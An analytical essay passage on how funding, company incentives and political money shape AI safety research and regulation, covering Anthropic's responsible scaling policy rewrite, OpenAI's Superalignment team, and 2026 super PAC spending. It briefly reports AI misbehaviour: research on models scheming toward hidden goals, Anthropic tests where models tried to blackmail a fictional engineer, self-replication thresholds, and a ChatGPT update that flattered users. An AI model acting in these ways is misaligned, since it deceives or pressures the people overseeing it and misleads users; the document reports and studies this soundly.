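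### A small circle

Hendrycks's complaint is part of a wider one that AI safety's funders and researchers know one another too well. Many live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and Transformer reported that some of them share offices, houses and partners. Such a narrow circle can lead a field to repeat earlier work. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic study of how computers handle language, complained to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability ignored their conferences and so kept rediscovering their methods.

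It can also make a field credulous. One group of critics noted that a small, overlapping set of researchers had written most of the alarming papers on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, and that these researchers already expected very powerful AI soon. The critics compared this work with research in the 1970s on teaching apes to use language, in which hopeful scientists read too much into the apes' behaviour. The critics take the risk of scheming seriously and want better experiments on it.

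The usual defence is that trust saves time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a long time in a field that moves this quickly. A funder who already knows an applicant can also skip weeks of checking. For years hardly anyone outside the circle wanted to do this work, so it isn't surprising that the people inside it became friends.

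This is a good defence of publishing quickly and of quickly funding people with a track record, but a weaker defence of letting friends choose the agenda. Knowing someone well helps a funder judge whether they are honest and competent, but not whether their research direction is right, because friends often share the same assumptions. A funder could also get outside criticism quickly by paying a sceptic to read a large proposal within a week.

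In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers. AI ethics studies harms such as biased decisions and asks who should be held responsible for them. Some ethics researchers say that worrying about extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI harms today. Roytburg and Miller used keywords to label 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 as safety, ethics or mixed. They then labelled authors by adding up the keywords in their papers. They report that 83% of collaborations were within one field.

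Part of that separation comes from the method. If two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both their labels, which pushes them onto the same side. Someone who has written only safety papers can't have collaborated with someone who has written only ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to be both. So the 83% can't describe people who work exclusively on one subject, although Roytburg and Miller say it does. They must have assigned at least some mixed authors to a side, and 51% of authors with two or more papers were mixed.

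Other results look weaker when compared with chance. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics authors, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection is fragile. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%. They found a clearer gap in the share of safety and ethics author pairs linked by five or fewer collaborations, which was 17%, compared with 22% with shuffled labels.

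The two groups therefore seem to work apart, though less than the headline figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide partly to separate funding streams, but they have no funding data to test this. They also left out preprints, where much AI safety research appears.

### Donors with Anthropic shares

Much of the circle's money may soon come from shares in one company, Anthropic, that its co-founders have pledged to charity and its employees may donate. A 2026 online essay argues that this wealth will bias AI safety research even if every donor is sincere.

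The essay argues that because Anthropic's staff share colleagues, advisers and a financial interest in the company, they will tend to fund evaluations that Anthropic can use and research that improves its models, and will seldom fund groups that want to stop the company. Nobody has to give an order, because organisations that the donors like will grow faster. It compares this to a drug company funding the institute that tests its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the testers honest, the institute becomes less able to announce that a drug doesn't work.

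A small part of the pledges would be enough to change the field. If other philanthropic funding stays at the expected 2026 level of about $1.85 billion, donors with Anthropic wealth would supply 40% of the total by giving about $1.2 billion a year. That is 1.1% of the $112 billion that the co-founders have pledged.

Several things could weaken the effect. Governments are spending more on AI safety, as are foundations with no roots in effective altruism, such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan. Some AI safety funders already take precautions against conflicts of interest. Anthropic's thousands of employees also disagree about many things, including the company's own safety rules, and some may give to its critics. The author accepts this and claims only that enough employees will agree for it to affect the total. But none of these things helps every kind of recipient. A government institute that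 depends on companies for access to their models may be no keener than Anthropic's staff to fund a campaign against those companies.

A reply to the essay pointed to a selection effect. People who think it wrong to build frontier models are unlikely to take a job at Anthropic, so its staff, even if their shares had turned out to be worthless, would probably have preferred research that companies can use. A pattern of donations to such research therefore wouldn't prove that the shares caused it.

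The essay lists three developments to look for within five years. Money from Anthropic shares should exceed 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits. Organisations that have called for binding limits on frontier AI should grow more slowly than the rest. METR should grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds government or other non-industry money. The essay says its argument would be wrong if most funding came from outside the industry and the organisations' findings had led to binding limits on Anthropic.

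These are useful commitments, but they don't test the claim very well. The 40% figure would show that the field depended on Anthropic's wealth, but not that the wealth had biased anything. Groups that want binding limits might grow slowly because other donors also find them unconvincing. METR is a single organisation, and the author concedes that it might thrive or struggle for unrelated reasons.

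A better test would compare donors who had similar views before any of them became rich. Some early employees of AI companies left with valuable shares and others left with little. If those who kept a large stake in Anthropic later gave less to its critics than former colleagues who had once shared their views, the shares would be the most likely reason. It is too early to run this test because many employees' shares are still locked up.

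## Whether companies adopt safety ideas that cost them money

Donors can keep a research direction going for years, but they can't make a company use the results. If financial interests determine which safety ideas companies use, companies can be expected to keep the ones that are cheap or help sell products, and to drop the expensive ones when competitors get close. A company that acts on its beliefs about safety instead can be expected to keep paying for a costly safeguard it thinks is necessary.

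Both views imply that companies will adopt cheap safeguards, so the promises worth studying are those that were likely to become expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic each made such a promise in 2023, less than three months apart.

### A promise to stop

An evaluation can show that a model is dangerous without settling what its developer should do next. In 2023 ARC Evals, the team that became METR, proposed that companies decide this in advance by adopting responsible scaling policies. *ARC Evals responsible scaling policies* defined such a policy as a developer's statement of which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) added that outsiders should be able to check whether the developer was keeping its commitments.

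Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy that September and thanked ARC Evals for its help. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's rules for labs that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at Level 2. A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to protect such a model well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal it, and not to release it if expert testers found a risk of catastrophe. It also promised to pause training or delay release if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

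Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called this commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the company's policy. A footnote added that danger from competitors' models would not make the same danger acceptable in Anthropic's own. The one exception, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, was that Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, in 2024, widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

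OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted eleven companies besides Anthropic that had one. Anthropic credits its own example, but governments were also pushing companies to adopt frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish one. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws requiring the largest developers to have one. These laws mainly require a company to write and publish its rules, which costs little, and let the company decide much of their content.

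### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic followed its policy the first time the policy became demanding. In May 2025 it switched on the Level 3 safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, although it wasn't certain that its new model had crossed the threshold that required them. Anthropic (2026) later said it had done this "at reasonable costs".

Anthropic had also been loosening its rules. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques. It also doubled the time allowed between tests to six months. In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month the Level 3 safeguards began, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign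 state. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the requirements changed somewhat when they were inconvenient.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the pledge to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to delaying a very capable model in only two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and it hasn't yet matched them. Neither covers a close race against careless competitors, which is when a pause would cost the most.

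Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem like the one in the five-company example, but its stated worry was that pausing alone could make the world less safe, rather than that it would lose money. It said the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Mint's *Guardrails off for Anthropic*.

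The company gave other reasons as well. Its tests could no longer rule out that a model was dangerous, but they couldn't prove that it was, so they hadn't persuaded governments or competitors to act. Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The strongest level of security against theft was, according to the research institute RAND, "currently not possible". Williams and Freund mention a further problem, that the pledge gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold. (The rewrite came a day after the US defence secretary threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic relaxed its safeguards for the military, but an unnamed source said that the two were unrelated.)

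The changes line up fairly well with cost, though the middle column here is a rough judgement:

| Part of the policy | Likely cost to Anthropic | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters against chemical and biological weapons | Moderate | Kept |
| Tests every three months | Staff time | Every six months from 2024 |
| Public reports on overall risk | Staff time, some embarrassment | Added in 2026 |
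| Security against theft by foreign governments | Very high | Now a recommendation to the whole industry |
| Pausing when safeguards fall behind | Possibly its place in the market | Dropped |

If companies judge safety ideas on their merits, Anthropic may have dropped the pledge because it had turned out to be a bad idea. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to give up fixed thresholds but a weaker reason to give up pausing, because Anthropic could have promised to pause when in doubt. It had taken the cautious course over Level 3, when it could afford to. The argument about competitors wasn't new, since the 2023 footnote had included a version of it. But competition had become fiercer, and the next safeguards were going to be much more expensive.

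But this doesn't show whether Anthropic was protecting its revenue or its ability to make AI safer, because either motive would be a reason to stay at the frontier. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came round to it, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to one that Anthropic wouldn't follow. They also pointed out that a company held back by a collective action problem should be campaigning hard for regulation, and thought Anthropic was doing too little. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive did ask for a law that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. On the same day he announced a six-week delay in training the next model, though no promise required it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose about 7%.

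### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

OpenAI's promise was less generous than it sounded. If the company had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and its total tripled every year, the promised 20 units would be under 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two.

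Even so, OpenAI apparently didn't deliver. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned and the company broke up the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. The same month Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

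The capital view easily explains this, because chips were scarce and any the team used were unavailable for products. OpenAI's leaders may also have come to think that the research didn't deserve so much computing power, though they never said so publicly. A third possibility is that the team lost its most powerful supporter, Sutskever, because he had helped to dismiss Altman halfway through the team's existence.

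### The board that lost

OpenAI's nonprofit board legally controlled the company and had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, who had no vote. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were leaving the board.

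Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered a job to Altman and to any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of them had a lot of money at stake, since investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. But many also admired Altman, and the directors never told them what he had done wrong.

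The directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, but they didn't control the staff or chips the company needed. This is the clearest example so far of capital outweighing formal authority, though the employees' support was also necessary.

The OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in 2023, and his return days later, is a poor example of financial interests overriding a safety idea. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded that the old board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because it was concerned about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a member of the old board, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Even on her account, the board wasn't trying to get OpenAI to adopt any particular safeguard.

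### The safety idea that customers liked

Learning from human feedback was easier for OpenAI to adopt. The company had first developed it as alignment research, and nobody had to promise to keep it, because ChatGPT would have been much worse without it. Dropping it would have lost a company customers within weeks, whereas a company may never notice a difference if it postpones better security.

The commercial version of the method can also work against its original purpose. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said it had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because trial users seemed to like it. The company withdrew the update within days, after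 users complained and posted examples online.

Companies therefore kept the method but used it for a different purpose. Pleasing the user and behaving well are often the same thing, but in this case they differed, and OpenAI first followed the measure that was better for sales. Its quick retreat suggests that bad publicity can make a safety problem expensive enough that a company will fix it.

### What company researchers can publish

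Companies also influence which safety problems outsiders hear about. A former OpenAI employee told the magazine Transformer that when the company reviewed papers, most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. A former OpenAI researcher told the magazine that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months. The apparent aim was to keep useful methods from competitors rather than to hide risks.

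Even a mild preference for reassuring results can distort the published record. Suppose a company's researchers have 50 alarming results and 50 reassuring ones, and reviewers approve half of the alarming results and 90% of the reassuring ones. Outsiders see 25 alarming papers and 45 reassuring ones, so 36% of the published papers are alarming instead of 50%. If researchers also avoid projects that they expect reviewers to block, the alarming share falls further, and a list of rejected papers wouldn't show that additional drop.

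All of this rests on a few people's accounts, most of them anonymous, and some former employees may have a grievance. Companies do publish findings that embarrass them, as when Anthropic reported that its models sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in tests. Review therefore doesn't block everything, but we can't tell from the published papers how much it does block.

### Safety-washing

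Critics call it safety-washing when a company uses talk of safety, or cheap safety work, to look more responsible than it is. Transformer contrasted AI companies with the tobacco industry, which denied that its product was dangerous. AI companies instead warn of catastrophe, then say they must be the ones to build the technology first because they will do it safely. Nolan reported that days before Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab.

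Researchers can sometimes check whether safety work is really about safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues compared many models' scores on safety tests with the models' general ability. On many of the tests, more capable models scored higher. A company could therefore train a more capable model, as it already planned to, and present the higher score as progress on safety.

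The companies' best answer comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive describes a "Race to the Top" where a responsible company makes its competitors behave better. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

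Companies value recruits, so this strategy could well work for safety practices that recruits can see and competitors can afford. The spread of safety frameworks fits that pattern. The strategy would work less well for a pause, since a competitor would rather lose a few recruits than give up its next model. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

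The claim about sacrifice is more persuasive, because a company that only wanted to look good wouldn't choose to lose much money. In 2022 Anthropic had a working version of Claude and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race, and OpenAI released ChatGPT first. That decision is hard to dismiss as safety-washing, but Anthropic was small then and had few customers to lose. For most of the other sacrifices, outsiders have only Amodei's word.

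### Who could have enforced the promises?

Nobody outside OpenAI could see how many chips the Superalignment team received, and the team had no contract to enforce. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. Anthropic could therefore abandon its pledge in the policy without breaking its own rules, and the only penalty was losing some people's trust.

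Money mattered in both cases, as well as weak enforcement. Enforcement matters only when someone has a reason to break a promise, and competition provided one. By contrast, nobody had to make OpenAI keep using human feedback. The November dispute also shows that a legal power may not be enough if the people using it depend on others for staff and computing power.

Still, none of these cases shows a worse safeguard being chosen over a better one because it had a richer backer. The usual result was no safeguard, or a promise to write reports, in place of the expensive one. These cases support the weaker claim about capital, that good ideas go unused unless somebody pays for them or compels companies to adopt them.

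Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is tiny for a company worth over a trillion dollars. Anthropic also meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. A law that enforces whatever a company promises gives the company a reason to promise less, so legislators who want an expensive safeguard will probably have to write it into the law themselves.

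## What political money buys

A law can impose a safeguard that no company would adopt alone, which gives companies and donors a reason to spend money on politics. That money might buy four things: meetings with officials, election victories, the silence of legislators who would otherwise speak up, and a change in how officials think. It could work well for one of these and badly for another, so a donor who easily gets meetings may still be unable to swing an election.

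### Meetings with officials

Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, and politicians like to meet people who agree with them. Donors would therefore get more meetings than other people even if their money made no difference. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) used an experiment to avoid this problem.

In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action wanted Congress to ban a chemical. It emailed the offices of 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, and asked each for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen local CREDO supporters, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The emails to a random third of the offices called these supporters "local campaign donors", and the rest called them "local constituents". The requests were otherwise the same.

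| Most senior person the office offered | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or higher | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or higher | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Describing the visitors as donors made little difference to whether they got a meeting, but a large difference to whom they met. Five of 64 members of Congress agreed to meet donors in person, compared with three of 127 for constituents. These numbers are small enough that the gap could be due to chance. The gap in meetings with senior staff is much less likely to be due to chance.

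The emails didn't claim that the visitors had given to the member in question, so the offices weren't simply repaying a favour. The offices may have hoped for a future donation, or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the bill, but Kalla and Broockman couldn't tell which. They also couldn't tell whether the meetings changed anyone's mind, because only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups.

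Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to local governments in five American states and found no evidence that officials treated donors better (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). But the law requires officials to answer these requests, so the result may not apply to favours such as a meeting with a chief of staff.

European Commission officials don't run for election, so nobody can donate to their campaigns, yet most of their meetings about AI are still with corporate interests. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, covers meetings about AI held in 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. It reports that corporate interests accounted for 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings and 66% of those held by members of the European Parliament. A few months later, Corporate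 Europe Observatory (2024) put the Commission figure for 2023 at 78%. The first count came out in November, so the second may include more meetings. But even if none of the added meetings were with corporate interests, the total would have had to grow by about a tenth to bring the share down that far.

Either figure is typical of the Commission. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026) reports that, in a later count by the same campaigners, 84% of the meetings held by 13 commissioners in 2025 were with business and 7.8% were with civil society.

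These counts don't include the requests that officials turned down. If companies sent 90% of the requests and got 86% of the meetings, officials would have been slightly less likely to accept a request from a company than from anyone else. The companies' advantage would then come from being able to afford enough lobbyists to keep asking. Officials writing rules for AI models also have to talk to the people who build them.

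Companies didn't get everything they wanted from these meetings. In late 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory warned that large member states, under pressure from the industry, were trying to leave the most advanced models unregulated. The final Act regulates them, though companies won the right to judge for themselves whether some of their systems count as high-risk. Access didn't depend only on money. Aleph Alpha, a German start-up far poorer than Google or Meta, had 12 high-level meetings with the German government in six months, some of them with the chancellor, probably because Germany wanted an AI company of its own.

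### Elections

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI in the American midterm elections of November 2026. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on an election as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. One network, Leading the Future, wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stricter regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went towards elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

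NDTV Profit reported the results two days after the vote:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates who won | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races undecided |

Leading the Future seems to have done much better with less money, but a network can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are sure to win. If 40 of its 48 candidates had been sure to win, it could have reached 41 wins by winning one of the other eight races.

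Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, advertised a success rate of about 92%. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had gone to losing causes.

Leading the Future also preferred safe seats. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the group spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in races that weren't close. Its largest spending in a close race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". White concluded that most of the money the crypto and AI industries spent on competitive races had backed losing candidates.

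Democrats did well everywhere and won control of Congress, and in the closest races most Republicans backed by AI money lost, whichever network it came from. Those losses don't prove the money was useless. A Republican who would have lost by eight points without the advertising and lost by five with it counts as a failure, even though the advertising worked. Public First's record may also overstate its influence, because some of its Democratic winners might have won without its help. Public opinion had also turned against the industry. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

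Even the amounts are uncertain. The two networks' totals add up to at least $117 million, but White's tracker shows only $79 million of AI super PAC spending on congressional races. Public First's total is self-reported, and some of the difference probably went to state races or through nonprofits.

Primaries are a better place to look for an effect, because the candidates all belong to the same party and a national swing can't explain who wins. By late October the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher in June.

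Bores lost even though the network supporting him spent $15 million, almost twice the $8 million spent attacking him. It is hard to tell what effect the spending had, because Lasher had been the favourite from the start and nobody knows how Bores would have done if both networks had stayed away. The attacks may have done more harm than the support could repair, or the two campaigns may have cancelled out. The result is also hard to call a defeat for AI safety, because Lasher campaigned on it too.

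Leading the Future won, but it lost two donors in the process. Brockman had given $25 million and planned to give the same again, but he backed out after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said he wouldn't give any more.

Even a candidate who wins may not do what the donor hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulations that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails on AI. Public First chose more candidates with a record on AI policy. Its winners include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado. They already held their views when Public First backed them, so it may have helped them gain more powerful positions, but it didn't have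 to change their minds.

But two like-minded members of Congress can't do much alone. A bill has to pass the House, normally win 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and avoid a presidential veto. A network that wants regulation needs all three, while one that wants no regulation can normally block a bill with 41 senators. The same amount of money is therefore more effective at blocking regulation than at passing it.

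### Silence

A donor who wants to prevent new laws may not need to win any elections. Suppose a senator is considering proposing an AI law but knows that a super PAC opposed to it has $20 million left. If the senator works on housing instead, the super PAC gets what it wants without spending the money. Kalla and Broockman similarly point out that if police looked only at robberies in which someone fired a gun, they would conclude that guns hardly matter to robbers.

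Leicht argues in *The Flood* that political money is already turning every race it enters into a race about AI, and that as a result, leaders in Congress encourage members not to take a stand and some candidates avoid the subject altogether.

Leicht also blames the safety side. In 2026 two members of the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, published a draft law that would have turned the most ambitious state rules for frontier AI into federal ones and given more money to the government's AI testing centre. In return, the industry would have got the ban on many state AI laws that it had long wanted. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht thinks other politicians with unusual ideas about AI safety will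 have noticed the advertisements.

The advertisers, though, thought that the state laws were worth keeping and that public opinion would get them a better deal later. Politicians have always criticised each other's bills, and a legislator who drops a proposal after hearing a good objection hasn't been silenced. Leicht, who liked the draft, admits that it probably wouldn't have passed anyway and offers no data on how many legislators have stopped speaking out.

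There is some evidence against the argument. Dozens of Democrats won in November after campaigning against the technology industry. Lasher talked about AI safety while Leading the Future was spending millions to defeat someone else who talked about it. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said in a syndicated story that NDTV Profit carried that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of angering voters over AI than of the industry's money. But attacking data centres is popular and needs little thought. Leicht worries about legislators with new and complicated proposals, who may still be keeping quiet.

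Researchers could test this by counting the statements members of Congress made about AI before and after the super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025. They could compare members who faced a difficult primary with members about to retire, who had nothing to fear from a super PAC. Suppose the members at risk went from ten statements a month to eleven, while the retiring members went from ten to sixteen. The difference of five would estimate how many statements a month the members at risk held back. The researchers would also need to count bills and specific proposals, because a member can talk about AI often without proposing anything. Retiring members may be more outspoken on every subject, so evidence of the super PAC's influence would require a wider gap for AI than for a subject such as healthcare.

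An experiment like Kalla and Broockman's would be more convincing. A campaign group could email congressional offices asking to discuss an AI bill and mention, in a random half of the emails, that AI super PACs had spent money in the member's state. If the offices told about the spending were less willing to talk, the most likely reason would be fear of the money. The midterms are another test. White argues that these super PACs get much of their power from legislators' belief that they win. If so, members should have become bolder after November.

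### How officials think

The best evidence that money can change officials' thinking comes from a course for judges. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran two-week economics courses. Companies and conservative foundations provided much of the funding, which paid for a beachside hotel where judges could bring their families. The teachers included the famous economists Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

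*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) studied the judges' decisions after the course. Judges who choose an economics course probably differ from those who don't, so the study compared only judges who attended at some point. For years the course had more applicants than places and accepted them in the order they applied, so the year a judge attended was partly luck. If the course had an effect, judges' decisions should have changed just after they attended, compared with those of colleagues who attended earlier or later.

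Appeal court judges used more economic language in their opinions and became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against the agencies that enforce labour and environmental law. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, perhaps because the economics of crime at the time stressed deterrence. Friedman liked to begin his lectures with the case for legalising drugs, and the increase was smaller and not statistically significant for drug offences.

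The results for labour and environmental cases are less certain than the others. In some versions of the analysis, but not others, judges' votes had begun to shift before they took the course, which could mean that judges who were already changing their minds chose to sign up. The method can also measure only short-term effects, because the judges in the comparison group eventually took the course too.

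Henry Manne, who founded the course, raised money for it by writing to eleven large companies and stressing what it might do for antitrust law, which restrains monopolies. Within weeks, ten of them had each sent $10,000. Yet the evidence that the course had an effect is weakest for antitrust, because Ash and colleagues had only about 100 suitable cases and most of the results were too imprecise to interpret. The companies may have changed a great deal of American law without getting the antitrust changes they paid for.

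This case can count as evidence for the influence of both money and ideas. Nobody bribed the judges, who heard mainstream economics from respected economists, and liberals such as Ruth Bader Ginsburg praised the course. Ash and colleagues suspect that it persuaded judges because the teachers had academic reputations to protect, which would mean that prestige helped too. But donors decided that judges would spend two weeks on economics rather than, say, the history of industrial accidents. One regular teacher recalled that the liberal economists mostly had to lecture on subjects where their politics hardly mattered. The study also casts doubt on Keynes's remark that few people take up new theories after thirty, since federal judges are nearly always older than that.

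AI safety donors have also tried to influence Washington by paying the salaries of people who work there. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), runs the best-known programme. It places fellows with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico reported that some of these fellows were helping to shape Congress's plans for AI.

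Critics told Politico that the fellows were drawing attention to distant catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also worried that a licence for training large models would favour OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had close ties to Open Philanthropy, over small competitors. Like the criticism of donors who own Anthropic shares, these criticisms could hold even if nobody gave orders.

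Defenders reply that Congress has very few staff who understand AI and can't match the industry's salaries. The fellows work for the legislator, who can ignore their advice. Scientific societies have sent fellows to Congress since 1973. Politico later found that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through one of these older programmes. If philanthropists stopped funding fellows, legislators might get more of their advice from people the companies fund.

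The study of judges can't settle this dispute. Judges make decisions themselves and vote publicly, while a fellow privately advises someone who may already have decided. An office that asks for an AI fellow is also likely to be interested in AI already, so it would probably propose more AI bills than other offices even if the fellow did nothing. It would be fairer to compare offices that got a fellow with offices that wanted the same fellow but didn't get them. Until someone makes that comparison, we can only guess whether the fellows captured Congress or merely informed it.

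### State laws that passed anyway

Money has not reliably stopped AI regulation. California, Colorado and New York have all passed major AI laws over objections from much of the industry. Companies also tried to get Congress to block such laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. The measure's opponents included parents' groups, state officials of both parties and many conservatives, and they could not have won by outspending the technology companies.

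California's AI safety legislation became weaker between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 the legislature passed a bill by Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors and build in a way to shut the models down, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophes. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed Wiener's follow-up bill, which Anthropic supported. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but does not require audits or a way to shut models down.

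New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that deals mainly with discrimination by automated systems, but the legislature postponed it before it took effect.

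This fits Peltzman's later view of regulation, that an industry often can't prevent it but strongly influences the details. It doesn't prove that money caused the outcome. Newsom said he vetoed the first bill because it regulated models by their size and ignored how risky their uses were, and some independent researchers agreed with him. The companies were also divided, and most of the large ones had already published safety frameworks, so the weaker law required little more of them. Still, in both California and New York, the companies lost in the legislature, where they had to persuade dozens of people, and did much better with the governor, who could decide alone.

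## Which ideas are taken up in a crisis

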